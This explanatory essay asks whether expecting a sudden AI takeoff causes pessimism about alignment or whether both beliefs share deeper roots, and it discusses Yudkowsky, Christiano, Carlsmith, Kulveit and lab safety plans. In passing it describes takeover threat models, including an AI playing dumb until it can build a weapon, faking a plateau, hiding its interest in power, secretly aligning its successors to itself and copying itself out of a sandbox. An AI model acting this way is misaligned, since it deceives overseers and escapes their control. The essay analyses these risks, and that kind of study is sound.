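# Do expectations of a sudden AI takeoff cause alignment pessimism, or do both come from shared views?

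## The two beliefs and the ways they could be linked

Takeoff means the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Some researchers expect a sudden jump, while others expect continuous progress, though it may be fast. Those who expect a jump often also think advanced AI will be very hard to control and will probably end in disaster. The first belief may cause the second, or both may come from a deeper view about what intelligence is, or simply from a pessimistic temperament or the people someone spends time with. One can study why people hold these beliefs together without settling whether the beliefs are true.

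### The terms

People who expect an AI takeoff of any speed usually do so because of a feedback loop, in which AI helps build better AI, which can then do more of the work. Scott Alexander's essay *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) starts with a programming assistant that does perhaps 1% of the work of making the next AI system. A better assistant might do 5% or 50%, and an AI that could do everything humans do would do all of it.

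A discontinuity is a jump in AI capability far above the earlier trend. Progress can be very fast without being discontinuous, because a smooth curve can also rise steeply. In *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (2020), Sammy Martin argues that a discontinuity requires a switch to a new growth mode, which appears as a step in capability or in its rate of increase, while a fast takeoff requires only a single mode that accelerates steeply.

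The common labels "slow" and "fast" blur this. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, as Alexander notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). So Christiano's slow takeoff includes a period in which the economy doubles about six times as fast as it does today.

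Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make a very capable AI reliably pursue what its makers intend. A catastrophe estimate, or p(doom), is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Someone who thinks alignment is hard will usually have a high catastrophe estimate, but they could think the problem nearly hopeless and still have a low estimate because they trust governments to stop anyone from building such an AI. Someone could also expect alignment to go fine and the future to go badly anyway, which is roughly the philosopher Will MacAskill's position. "Pessimism" below means a high catastrophe estimate.

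These estimates also depend a good deal on the exact question. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* lays out the figures Christiano gave in 2023: 22% for an AI takeover, 11% for a takeover that kills most people, and 46% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. The 46% is the sum of the 22% takeover risk, a 9% chance of mass death by other routes, such as a more destructive war, and a 15% chance of ruining the future in some other way. A survey with a loosely worded question could record his estimate as any of the three figures. The takeover figure is the closest to a catastrophe estimate as defined here.

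### Yudkowsky, Christiano and their camps

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano are the standard representatives of the pairing. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, expects AI capabilities to jump suddenly. He compares advanced AI to the atomic bomb, arguing that no slightly worse bomb appeared the year before as a warning. Christiano replies that whenever people can build something impressive, they could usually have built a somewhat less impressive version a little earlier. The two debated this on a chat server in September 2021.

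Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden takeoff, is more pessimistic than Christiano, who expects a gradual one. Yudkowsky thinks that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would almost certainly lead to extinction. Christiano's estimate of catastrophe is 22%, which is alarming but far lower. According to Alexander, Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

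In *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who leans towards Yudkowsky's side, generalises from the two men to two camps. One is more optimistic, leans towards slow takeoff and values experiments on existing systems, while the other is more pessimistic, leans towards fast takeoff and wants to solve problems in theory before they appear in practice. Kosoy also calls the takeoff disagreement upstream of several others, which sounds like a causal claim, but the attitude to experiments might well drive both the views on takeoff and the degree of optimism.

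The 2021 debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky gives another reason to look for deeper causes. They tried to agree on predictions for the next five years that would distinguish their views, and found it surprisingly hard. Christiano expects steady growth, and Yudkowsky expects steady growth until a sudden takeoff at the end, so both expect to see much the same things for a long time. Since observations do so little to distinguish the two views, people must be relying on something else, whether a general picture of intelligence or a habit of weighing certain kinds of evidence.

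### Facts, beliefs and reasons

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a sudden jump in AI capabilities would make alignment harder, or at least that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything humans can.) Martin offers a reason that doesn't depend on speed, comparing two futures that unfold over the same number of years, only one of which contains a jump. On the smooth path, a weaker AI can supervise a slightly stronger one, which supervises the next, and so on. At a jump, the gap between supervisor and supervised is probably too wide for that to work.

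Whether the same people expect both a jump in AI capabilities and disaster is a separate question from whether jumps are dangerous. An argument that jumps are dangerous shows how someone could get from the first belief to the second, but not that anyone did. Martin's argument could be sound and still have changed no one's mind, because everyone who worries about jumps was already worried. It could also have frightened many readers even if it is unsound.

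One way to find out is to ask people for their reasons, and some have volunteered them. In a 2025 comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill expects that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring three to five years' worth of progress at current rates, while others expect ten years' worth or far more. He writes that this "might well be the cause" of much of the difference in optimism between himself and more worried colleagues. His own estimate of existential risk from AI is 1–10%. He is saying fairly plainly, though with a hedge, that a belief about takeoff lowers his estimate of catastrophe, but that belief concerns how large the acceleration will be rather than whether progress will be discontinuous.

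Max Harms, who works at MIRI, reports the opposite in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). IABIED is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, set out their case. Harms says the case does not rest on an intelligence explosion, a runaway loop of AI improving AI. He says catastrophe remains the most likely outcome even if progress is fairly slow, and that the book's illustrative scenario deliberately uses AIs that can't improve themselves much. Clara Collier, whose review had called the explosion a key part of the book's story, conceded in her reply to Harms that she had put this too strongly. But she still thinks the scenario makes sense only if there is "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous system and everything before it. She thinks Yudkowsky and Soares sincerely but mistakenly believe their scenario doesn't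 need one.

Harms and Collier disagree about what the case logically requires, which is a separate question from how Yudkowsky came to accept it. He was already defending a very fast takeoff in 2008, in a long blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. A person can reach a conclusion for one reason, find other reasons later, and then truthfully say that the original one no longer matters. Nothing in the exchange shows that this happened, but a list of current reasons wouldn't reveal it if it had.

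### Possible structures

There are five arrangements to consider. The arrows run from cause to effect.

- Direct path: expecting a jump → pessimism
- Reverse path: pessimism → expecting a jump
- Shared root: expecting a jump ← background view → pessimism
- Mixture: background view → expecting a jump → pessimism, and also background view → pessimism
- General pessimism or group membership: expecting a jump ← temperament or community → pessimism

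For a single person, a little arithmetic gives the size of the direct path. Let *p* be the person's probability of a jump, *h* the probability of catastrophe if there is a jump, and *s* the probability of catastrophe if progress stays smooth. Then

catastrophe estimate = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *s*.

Suppose two people both put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if AI capabilities jump suddenly (*h*) and 10% if they grow gradually (*s*). If one gives a jump an 80% probability (*p*) and the other gives it 20%, their overall estimates of catastrophe should be 42% and 18%. Now suppose *h* is 90% and *s* is 85%, because both people think nobody can steer a mind much smarter than a human, however gradually it arrives. The same difference in *p* then separates their estimates by only three points, 89% against 86%. When Harms says that the case for pessimism doesn't depend on an explosion, he is in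 effect saying that *h* and *s* are close together. Alexander points out that a sudden takeoff would put one developer in full control, free to do everything right without the usual lobbying of governments. Someone who gave that advantage enough weight could set *h* below *s*, and expecting a jump would then make them less pessimistic.

Pessimism could also lead people to expect a jump. Sometimes this may be bias, since a person already convinced of disaster will easily believe a story in which nobody has time to react. But there is also an argument for it, which Alexander attributes to Yudkowsky. Suppose a hostile AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best plan is to play dumb for a year. Humans would see little change and then a catastrophe, even though the AI's intelligence had grown smoothly throughout.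 So anyone who expects AIs to be misaligned and deceptive has a reason to expect at least an apparent jump. Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), thinks the plan would fail, because developers keep training AIs to do impressive things and the training would weed out any system that held back. If he is right, this argument gives pessimists no reason to expect a jump.

A shared root is a background view that makes a person more likely both to expect a sudden takeoff and to be pessimistic about alignment. One candidate is the compact core, the hypothesis that general intelligence rests on a few simple principles which, once found, quickly give broad ability. Steven Byrnes argues for a version of it in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). In the mixture, the shared root adds to pessimism partly by leading people to expect a sudden takeoff and partly independently of that expectation.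 This may be the most natural arrangement, since someone who accepts a sweeping view about intelligence would probably draw more than one conclusion from it.

General pessimism and group membership could each cause both beliefs, as a shared underlying view could, but neither is a reason to hold them. The general factor of doom is the hypothesis that people answer many separate risk questions from one overall feeling of pessimism. As for group membership, someone who has spent years reading Yudkowsky has met both beliefs in the same writer's work and may have adopted them together. The vocabulary of the debate also makes the two beliefs easy to combine. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, a summary of the 2021 debate, labels the two sides "gradualist" and "catastrophist". The contrast comes from geology, where a catastrophist is someone who thinks sudden upheavals shaped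 the earth, but in a discussion of AI risk, few readers will take the word to mean only suddenness and not disaster as well.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 people, half hold some root view. Each person who holds it has a 0.8 probability of expecting a sudden takeoff and a 0.7 probability of being pessimistic about alignment. For everyone else, both probabilities are 0.2. Within each half, the two beliefs are independent, so neither influences the other.

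Of the 500 holders, 400 expect a jump, and 280 of those are pessimistic. Another 70 holders are pessimistic without expecting a jump. Of the 500 others, 100 expect a jump and 20 of those are pessimistic, while 80 are pessimistic without expecting one. Adding the halves together gives this:

| | Pessimistic | Not pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Expects a jump | 300 | 200 |
| Doesn't expect a jump | 150 | 350 |

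In this population, expecting a jump has no effect on pessimism, even though 60% of people who expect one are pessimists, compared with 30% of the rest. Someone who saw only this table might wrongly conclude that expecting a jump doubles a person's chance of being a pessimist.

A different 1,000 people could produce the same table without a root view causing both beliefs. In this group, half expect a jump for various reasons unrelated to risk. After thinking through what a jump would mean, 60% of them become pessimists, while 30% of the others become pessimists on other grounds. The same table can also arise if pessimism comes first, with 450 pessimists and 550 others, and two-thirds of the pessimists and four in eleven of the others then come to expect a jump. A larger survey wouldn't help distinguish these explanations, since it would only measure the same four numbers more precisely.

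### Telling the structures apart

Comparing people who share the root is the most direct way to learn more. In the shared-root population, 70% of people who hold the root view and 20% of those who don't are pessimists, whether or not they expect a jump, so the 30-point gap disappears within each group. In the direct-path population, the gap remains whichever background view we use to divide people. In a mixture, the gap is smaller but does not disappear. The table below gives the share of pessimists in each group, with invented figures for the mixture that again reproduce the original four numbers.

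| | Holders who expect a jump | Holders who don't | Others who expect a jump | Others who don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared root only | 70% | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| Direct path only | 60% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Mixture | 65% | 50% | 40% | 25% |

In the mixture a gap of 15 points remains in both groups, so half of the original gap comes from the takeoff belief itself.

All of this assumes that researchers have measured the right root accurately. Suppose a survey question about the root misclassifies one person in five at random. In the population with no direct path, among people recorded as holding the root view, 67% of those who expect a jump are then pessimistic, compared with 45% of those who don't. Among people recorded as not holding it, the figures are 45% and 23%. The gap of about 22 points in each group comes entirely from the measurement error. Conversely, if people come to doubt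 the evidence from today's AI systems because they expect a jump, that doubt is a step on the direct path, and comparing only people who share it would hide a real effect. Selection effects, which arise when people are chosen for a survey or choose to take it partly because of their beliefs, can also create or remove a gap before anyone makes a comparison.

Changes of mind give a separate test. If a hundred people in the direct-path population stop expecting a jump, the number of pessimists among them should drift from about 60 towards 30. In the shared-root population it should stay at 60, provided that whatever changed their minds didn't affect the root. That condition is hard to meet, because a person who stops expecting a jump after ceasing to believe in a compact core has lost the root, and their catastrophe estimate may fall for that reason. A narrow piece of news, such as a flaw in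 one argument about how quickly AI could improve itself, is therefore a much cleaner test than a general change of outlook. The order of events also helps in checking for the reverse path. If someone's catastrophe estimate rose years before they took a jump seriously, expecting a jump can't have caused the rise.

Some people hold one belief without the other. This shows that the link is loose and that a jump doesn't logically imply pessimism, but it does little to show which structure is right, because 350 of the 1,000 people in the table hold only one of the beliefs under every structure described above. Their other views are more informative. Among people who expect a jump in the shared-root population, 70% of root holders are pessimists, compared with only 20% of non-holders. Under the direct path alone, the two groups would be equally pessimistic.

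Kosoy is a real case close to this kind, finding a "fast-ish" takeoff fairly plausible but being more optimistic than Yudkowsky. Kosoy's stated reasons are that transformative AI is further off and that Kosoy's own research programme is promising. Neither reason bears on whether a jump is dangerous. The direct path from takeoff views to pessimism could therefore be operating at full strength here, with other considerations lowering Kosoy's estimate of the risk.

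Christiano is harder to classify. He doesn't expect sharp capability gains, and he thinks researchers can learn a lot from experiments before AI becomes dangerous. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he writes that AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity. He also writes that the transition from AI with a large impact to an unrecognisable world will probably take years and could take months, and that this makes alignment harder. So he accepts much of the argument that fast change is a reason for pessimism, even though he expects a smooth takeoff. If a survey asked him only whether he expects a discontinuity, he would look like a gradualist with an oddly high catastrophe estimate, and the results wouldn't show that some of his worry comes from speed.

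## Arguments that expecting a jump leads to pessimism

Christiano expects smooth progress and still worries about its speed, so there must be more than one argument from takeoff beliefs to pessimism. There are at least four. A jump in AI capabilities could come without early failures to warn people. It would leave them no intermediate AIs to study or use for alignment work. It would take AI outside the conditions in which anyone had tested the safety methods, and it would give governments and companies no time to react. Not all of these arguments require a discontinuity, though people tend to treat them as one.

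### Warning failures

A weak AI that is already inclined to misbehave will usually do so clumsily. For example, it lies and gets caught, or sets off an alarm while trying to break out of a test environment. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), calls such failures warning shots. He would rather they happened early, while the AI is still easy to correct and researchers have time to work out what went wrong.

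Jan Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) gives an example in which developers keep testing a large model on deception tasks as it trains. If progress is smooth, the model can't go from being very bad at deception to killing everyone in a single training step. There will first be a period when it tries to deceive people but isn't much good at it, which a jump could skip.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company recently learned from a model's failures. During limited internal use, a model built for long-running tasks failed in ways that the company's pre-release tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The company could do this because the model, though capable enough to fail in a new way, wasn't capable enough to cause a failure the company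 couldn't recover from.

A discontinuity can prevent warnings altogether, while a very fast takeoff leaves people too little time to act on them. But Carlsmith points out that warnings could also fail to appear when capabilities rise gradually. An AI may need much the same awareness to see the benefits of seizing power as to see that it would get caught. If so, it would start hiding its interest in power almost as soon as it had one. Developers who penalise an AI for lying may also teach it only to avoid the lies they can detect. Someone who accepts these points already expects few useful warnings, so learning that a jump is likely shouldn't make them much more pessimistic in this respect.

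### Intermediate systems

Intermediate systems are useful even when they don't fail, because researchers can experiment on them and use each one to help align the next, as on Martin's smooth path. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives the example of using GPT-5 to align GPT-6.

Very fast progress makes intermediate AI systems hard to use for supervising their successors, but only a discontinuity removes those systems. Suppose twelve generations of AI separate today's systems from one that could overpower humanity, and each generation can safely supervise only the next. Building a generation takes one month and testing it takes three. After a year of smooth progress, the dangerous AI exists, but the testers, who work on one generation at a time, have finished only three. The developers could have waited for the testers at each generation, which would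 have stretched the one year to nearly four. Now suppose the fifth generation leads straight to the twelfth. Waiting no longer helps, because generations six through eleven, which the testers need, don't exist.

In the comments under Kulveit's essay, one reader doubts that this difference matters in practice. The reader imagines a new algorithm that takes an AI from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours, passing through every level in between. Kulveit replies that developers with fast enough oversight could still notice and stop halfway. In a version the reader finds more realistic, the transition takes a year or two, but people mostly waste the time because the safety problems have no easy solutions and competition rules out a pause. Another commenter adds that a misaligned AI could fake a plateau at about human level, so that developers wouldn't know when to stop.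 Here Kulveit and his critics are arguing less about how smoothly AI will progress than about whether anyone would use the chance to stop, so continuous progress will give little comfort to someone with little faith in AI companies.

### Untested conditions

Engineers trust a safety method because it has worked in tests. If AI then becomes very different from the systems they tested, those tests may be a poor guide to how the method will perform. A large jump makes this problem worse, but some of it remains even if progress is smooth. At some point an AI will exist that could defeat humanity if it tried. Earlier AIs will not have had that option, so nobody will have seen what an AI does with it.

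*Contra Collier on IABIED* illustrates the point with an asteroid that humanity has one chance to deflect. Engineers already have a good deal of relevant knowledge about spacecraft, but they can't practise on the real asteroid because humanity wouldn't survive a miss. Harms adds that weaker AIs might refrain from scheming simply because they would gain nothing from it, so the first AI to seriously try could also be the first able to succeed.

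Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), the review Harms was answering, holds that continuous progress gives people more than one shot, even if it is relatively fast. Harms thinks it gives them several shots at easier, related problems. So they disagree about how much people can learn from success with an AI that can't take over about one that can. A jump widens the gap between those two AIs and so weakens the evidence. But a wide gap makes little difference to someone who thinks the evidence is nearly worthless across even a small one.

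### Time to react

The worry about institutions depends only on the speed of change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, considers a century of technological progress compressed into a few years. New weapons and AI-enabled autocracies would force people to make hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. If the century takes five years, a treaty that takes four years to negotiate will arrive after eighty years' worth of change, even if that change is perfectly smooth.

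Carlsmith thinks that serious AI failures would normally lead to corrections. Companies would recall products and governments would pass laws, perhaps banning some systems, much as nuclear accidents led countries like the United States to cut back on nuclear power. A rapid escalation in AI capabilities leaves less time for these corrections. It also turns a small head start into a large advantage in capability, which could help a power-seeking AI as well as a company.

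People who say they're pessimistic because takeoff will be fast may be worried that governments will respond too slowly, and may not expect a discontinuity at all. MacAskill's explanation of his own optimism also depended on speed, in his case how much progress would fit into a year.

### Continuity as a general habit of thought

Kulveit thinks the disagreement is not just about takeoff, because intuitions about whether the world is continuous or discontinuous are among the few main dimensions along which all opinion on AI safety varies. Someone with the discontinuous intuition sorts AIs into two sharply separated kinds. Narrow systems are too weak to kill anyone or help much with alignment, and they can't deceive people competently. General systems could solve alignment but will kill everyone by default, and nobody can detect their deceptions. In this view, lessons from narrow systems don't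 carry over to general ones.

Kulveit notes that none of these assumptions logically requires the others. Someone could expect AI to improve smoothly over time and still think that a system either has general reasoning or doesn't. In practice, he says, people's views on them seem strongly correlated. He offers two explanations. One is that people's intuitions about continuity come from how they do mathematics, built up over a lifetime of technical reasoning, so single observations barely change them. The other is that once someone assumes a fundamental jump in one important variable, they can often carry it over to the rest.

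Expecting a sudden takeoff and believing that alignment methods will break may share a root, if one general intuition produces both. The expectation may instead lead directly to the belief, if people start with a jump in takeoff and carry it over to deception and alignment. Kulveit's remarks fit the shared root better, since he says continuity assumptions go well beyond takeoff speeds. His example is whether researchers can learn much about alignment from systems short of AGI, which he considers a typical continuity question that has little to do with takeoff speed.

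His evidence is fairly thin. He observes that Christiano and Yudkowsky seemed no closer to agreement in late 2021 than when Christiano wrote about takeoff in 2018, which fits a deep intuition but also an ordinary stubborn disagreement. (A commenter doubts that they discussed takeoff speeds at all between those dates.) He bases the correlation between dimensions on his impression of the field, not a count. The account is also somewhat circular as an explanation of pessimism. If "alignment methods stop working at the cliff" is itself one of the continuity assumptions, the account already includes part of the pessimism it is meant to explain. A better test would look at people who expect a smooth takeoff but a sharp boundary in generality or deception. If they are as pessimistic as people who expect a jump in everything, expecting a sudden takeoff probably contributes little to pessimism.

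Kulveit also reviews a list of reasons for expecting disaster that Yudkowsky published in 2022, and finds that discontinuity is a strong component of thirteen. One of his commenters reviews many of the same items and finds that they still hold in a slow takeoff. For example, the commenter takes one item to mean that AI will be able to kill everyone before it can help anyone prevent this. That claim is about the order in which abilities arrive, so it could be true even if AI improves smoothly. Kulveit himself writes that "continuity does not imply safety". He can imagine humans aligning individual AIs almost perfectly and still ending up powerless in a world they no longer understand.

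### A safety plan that relies on continuity

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), lists approximate continuity among its core assumptions. The plan assumes that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly and predictably as developers add computing power, research effort and data.

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind don't assume that progress will be continuous in calendar time. If AI automates AI research, research effort will rise sharply and capability will follow. They see a significant chance that progress would then look sudden in calendar time, though it would still be gradual relative to effort. They hope to keep up by having AI do much of the safety work, so that effort on safety grows along with effort on capability. One could therefore agree entirely with them about continuity and still expect what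 most people would call a sudden takeoff.

The plan tolerates some surprises, as long as they are rare, affect only narrow abilities, and don't take an AI from useless to reliable at a task in one step. Larger jumps would undermine much of it. The company intends to test its methods on each generation of AI and find mistaken assumptions as they arise. It prepares for abilities that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale and leaves anything stronger for later. It also uses forecasts to time its safeguards, for example by strengthening an AI's sandbox before the AI is likely to be able to copy itself out. After an unforeseen jump, the access controls and monitoring would remain, but engineers would have designed them for a weaker AI. Shah and colleagues say that if capabilities became completely unpredictable, adequate protection would cost too much to be feasible.

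They think that if AI went in one step from current chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they would very likely have missed some major problem. They don't expect such a jump, but their claim is a conditional form of the argument that expecting one leads directly to pessimism.

Their first evidence that it won't hold is the history of technology. When thousands of people try to improve something, they divide the work into many smaller problems. A breakthrough on one usually leaves the others as bottlenecks, so overall progress is smaller than the breakthrough would suggest. Katja Grace and colleagues searched for exceptions and found several cases in which some measure of a technology jumped by more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. Because they had searched so widely, Grace still put the base rate for a discontinuity in AI fairly low.

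AI progress looks smooth when researchers average over many tasks. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power that went into the model. Owen's predictions of broad benchmark scores were rougher, with errors of up to 20 points when extrapolating across a tenfold increase in computing power. Sudden gains do occur on single tasks, but most are under 50 points. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases of a model going from chance to above 90%, and in the two they describe, the newer model used roughly ten times as much computing power as the older one, or more.

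Some sudden gains may come from how answers are scored. Suppose a ten-word answer earns a point only if every word is right. A model that gets each word right half the time, independently, will score about 0.1%. At 80% per word it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%. The score stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though the underlying skill improves steadily. Shah and colleagues accept this explanation for many reported jumps, but they note that people often care about the whole answer, and that researchers may not find the smooth measure until after the jump has surprised them.

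They take threshold effects most seriously as a reason why future AI might jump. For example, reasoning might have to reach a certain level of coherence before many abilities become possible at once. They reply that other technologies have thresholds too, and discontinuities are still rare there. They admit that nobody has a theory that rules out jumps, and that a new way of improving models already in use could suddenly give untested abilities to a great many people. They also say that a shift to a different paradigm of AI development would force them to rethink the whole plan. Committed believers in a jump will object here, since many of them expect the jump to come from just such a shift.

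All this is good evidence that DeepMind's approach depends on continuous AI progress, but weaker evidence about why anyone at DeepMind is more or less worried. The plan contains no estimates of catastrophe risk, and a company that intends to build AGI by trial and error has a practical need to assume that trial and error will work.

### Continuity as a stated reason for optimism

OpenAI used to picture AGI as a discontinuous moment but now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, according to its March 2025 *How we think about safety and alignment*. Under the old view, OpenAI could only practise for that moment by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, as it did when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. Under the new view, it makes each system safe by learning from the last one, so releasing systems helps. OpenAI adds that people in the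 field who expected discontinuous progress saw the release of ChatGPT as a setback for safety, while those who expected continuous progress saw it as a chance to learn.

OpenAI says that its belief about takeoff changed and that its view of what is safe changed as a result. Some outsiders doubt this account. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history and, as Fortune (2025) reported, of tilting towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, in which one member of staff speaks only for themselves, suggests that OpenAI needed to change its mind about something, because its decisions looked dangerously misguided by its own earlier standards. If that's right, a wish to release products led to both the belief in continuity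 and the optimism. The MIRI writer also wonders whether OpenAI uses "continuous" to mean slow and gradual, but finds that this doesn't fit either, because OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s, and being able to predict a change that large doesn't make it safe.

Individuals also give continuity as a reason for optimism. In a late-2025 exchange about whether alignment is still unsolved, one optimist argued that it is easier than expected because people can fail at it many times and learn, as engineers learn from a collapsed bridge. The optimist held that no new model will suddenly be able to take over, because new models need enormous amounts of capital, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been extremely smooth. On this view, an aligned AI can therefore supervise a successor that is only slightly smarter.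 The argument clearly goes from expecting gradual progress to optimism about alignment, though the optimist also relied on evidence from present models about how AIs acquire values.

The more worried researcher on the other side agreed that progress was smooth and that a single new model probably couldn't take over the world, but worried about sabotage. Companies will use each AI to help design the next, and a misaligned AI could secretly align its successor to itself instead of to humans, leaving any takeover to its descendants. The researcher added that progress is a smooth exponential, so each new model is further ahead of its predecessor than the last one was. Another participant objected that this depends on the units. On scales that work like chess ratings, AI has been improving at a roughly constant rate, while the length of the tasks it can complete has been growing exponentially.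 Two people can therefore agree that progress has been smooth and still disagree about whether supervision gets harder with each new model.

### How much a jump adds

Carlsmith's report keeps its argument for AI risk separate from any view of takeoff, though he notes that some people treat discontinuity as essential to the basic argument. He distinguishes takeoffs that are fast, that are discontinuous, that leave one group far ahead, and that are driven by AI improving AI, and he assumes none of these. He argues that people will have strong incentives to build AIs that can plan and that understand how to gain power, and that safe versions will be much harder to build than versions that merely look safe enough to use. Some of these AIs, he argues, will seek power, and together they may get enough of it to disempower humanity permanently, even if no single AI dominates.

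This shows that pessimism doesn't logically depend on expecting a jump. A jump could still add to the risk, and Carlsmith says that rapid escalation would make correction harder. In terms of the earlier formula, he has argued that *s*, the probability of catastrophe on a smooth path, is well above zero, but not that it equals *h*, the probability of catastrophe given a jump.

In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of this kind of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. These overall estimates don't show how much he thinks a jump would add to the risk. In an invented example, someone who gives a jump a 20% chance could reach an overall estimate of 10% by putting the risk at 30% after a jump and 5% otherwise, or at 10% either way. Carlsmith's remark is compatible with both sets of figures, but only the first gives a reason to worry more if a jump becomes more likely.

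The higher someone's *s*, the less expecting a jump can raise their estimate of disaster. Moving the probability of a jump from 20% to 80% can add up to 54 points to the estimate if they put *s* at 10%, but no more than 6 points if they put it at 90%. The direct path could therefore matter a great deal among moderately worried people and hardly at all among those who are nearly certain of disaster. Collier thinks near-certainty makes no sense without a radical discontinuity, which implies that nobody should put *s* at 90%.

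According to her review, Yudkowsky assumed in 2006 that programmers would design AIs by hand, and argued that an AI's values would change suddenly and drastically as it improved itself during takeoff. The 2025 book argues that AIs will have alien values because developers grow them through training and can't write in ethics directly. The conclusion is the same, but the argument no longer needs a takeoff. Expecting a jump may have made Yudkowsky pessimistic at first, and he may later have found reasons that would also hold on a smooth path. Or his pessimism may never have rested on the jump, and he may have explained it with whatever argument was plausible for the AI of the time. A third possibility is that a single view of intelligence led him to expect a jump and to make both arguments about values, as it might for someone who accepts Byrnes's case for a compact core.

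## A compact core of general intelligence as a shared root

If the compact core hypothesis is right, a machine built on a few simple principles could learn physics, law or plumbing much as a person does, without its makers adding a separate ability for each. People who reject the hypothesis think intelligence is a large stock of partial skills and facts that a person or machine has to build up piece by piece.

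The hypothesis is about the learning algorithm, which could be simple even if what it learns is as complex as the world. A brain that knows French holds a vast number of details about the language, however simple the rule it used to learn them. So the complexity of a trained AI's knowledge is not evidence against a compact core.

### Architecture and content in 2008

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this in late 2008, in a blog debate that MIRI later published as a book. According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they discussed both how likely a very fast takeoff was and the need for a theory of how to make AI friendly, so their readers met the two subjects together from the start.

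Part of the argument was about two projects by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. In the 1980s he built Eurisko, a program that could improve itself. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had made, but that it lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets humans search quickly through possibilities. Lenat instead concluded from Eurisko that AIs learn slowly because they know so little, so he started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand until the system knew enough to read and ask questions for itself.

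Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible, and in December 2008 he argued that if architecture matters less than people think, a sudden takeoff caused by better architecture is less likely. He added that a system like Cyc could hardly be very dangerous, however much it knew, as long as it only drew conclusions and asked questions. So a single example led him to doubt both a sudden takeoff and the danger, as we would expect if the two views had a shared root. But his doubt about the danger comes from the limits on what Cyc could do, and a designer could put the same limits on an AI with a simple core.

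Hanson thought that his dispute with Yudkowsky came partly from an inclination towards architecture or towards content. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, he leans towards content because most of the value in tools lies in specialised ones, and he sees no reason for intelligence to be different. He also argues that academics like to reduce their subjects to simple essences, but organisms and industries improve through lots of little things. Hanson is much less worried about AI than Yudkowsky is, which fits the idea of a shared root. But his stated reason is that AI doesn't look much worse than other futures in how much value it would destroy, and he could make that judgement about the other futures whether or not intelligence has a core.

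Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of the two men's predictions. Language models far outdo Cyc and don't need its database, and Hanson had partly conceded the point by 2011. It is less clear who was right about the core. The transformer, the basic design behind language models, is fairly simple, but the models learn from an enormous body of human text, which looks a lot like content. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has described GPT-4 as improving on GPT-3 in a hundred small ways, while others attribute most of the difference to more computing power. Both sides can find support in this record, so neither has much reason to switch. This makes causes harder to study, because the clearest evidence would come from people who stopped believing in the core and then did or didn't change their other beliefs.

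### The core in the 2021 conversations

In September 2021 Yudkowsky talked first with the AI researcher Richard Ngo and then with Christiano. An early reader of the exchanges with Ngo thought the main crux was the shape of the space of possible minds and what it implied about takeoff. On this reading, a view about minds affects the rest of the disagreement at least partly by shaping expectations about takeoff.

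At Ngo's request, Yudkowsky also wrote a running commentary on Christiano's 2018 essay about takeoff speeds, published in Yudkowsky and Christiano. Christiano expects a slightly worse AI to come just before an incredibly intelligent one, and he had argued that the earlier AI would already transform the world almost as much. Yudkowsky calls this step invalid because an earlier system can contain 95% of the later technology without having anywhere near 10% of its effect. As an example, he asks which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value.

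Yudkowsky expects AI to behave this way because he believes in such a core. He infers from the difference between chimpanzees and humans that a small change in design can add whole areas of ability at once. Christiano's forecast would then require AI developers to miss the core for years while shallower systems spread through the economy and doubled world output. Yudkowsky grants that large transformers follow a somewhat smoother path, because they memorise shallow patterns across very wide areas. He expects less of this from systems like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned games by trial and error.

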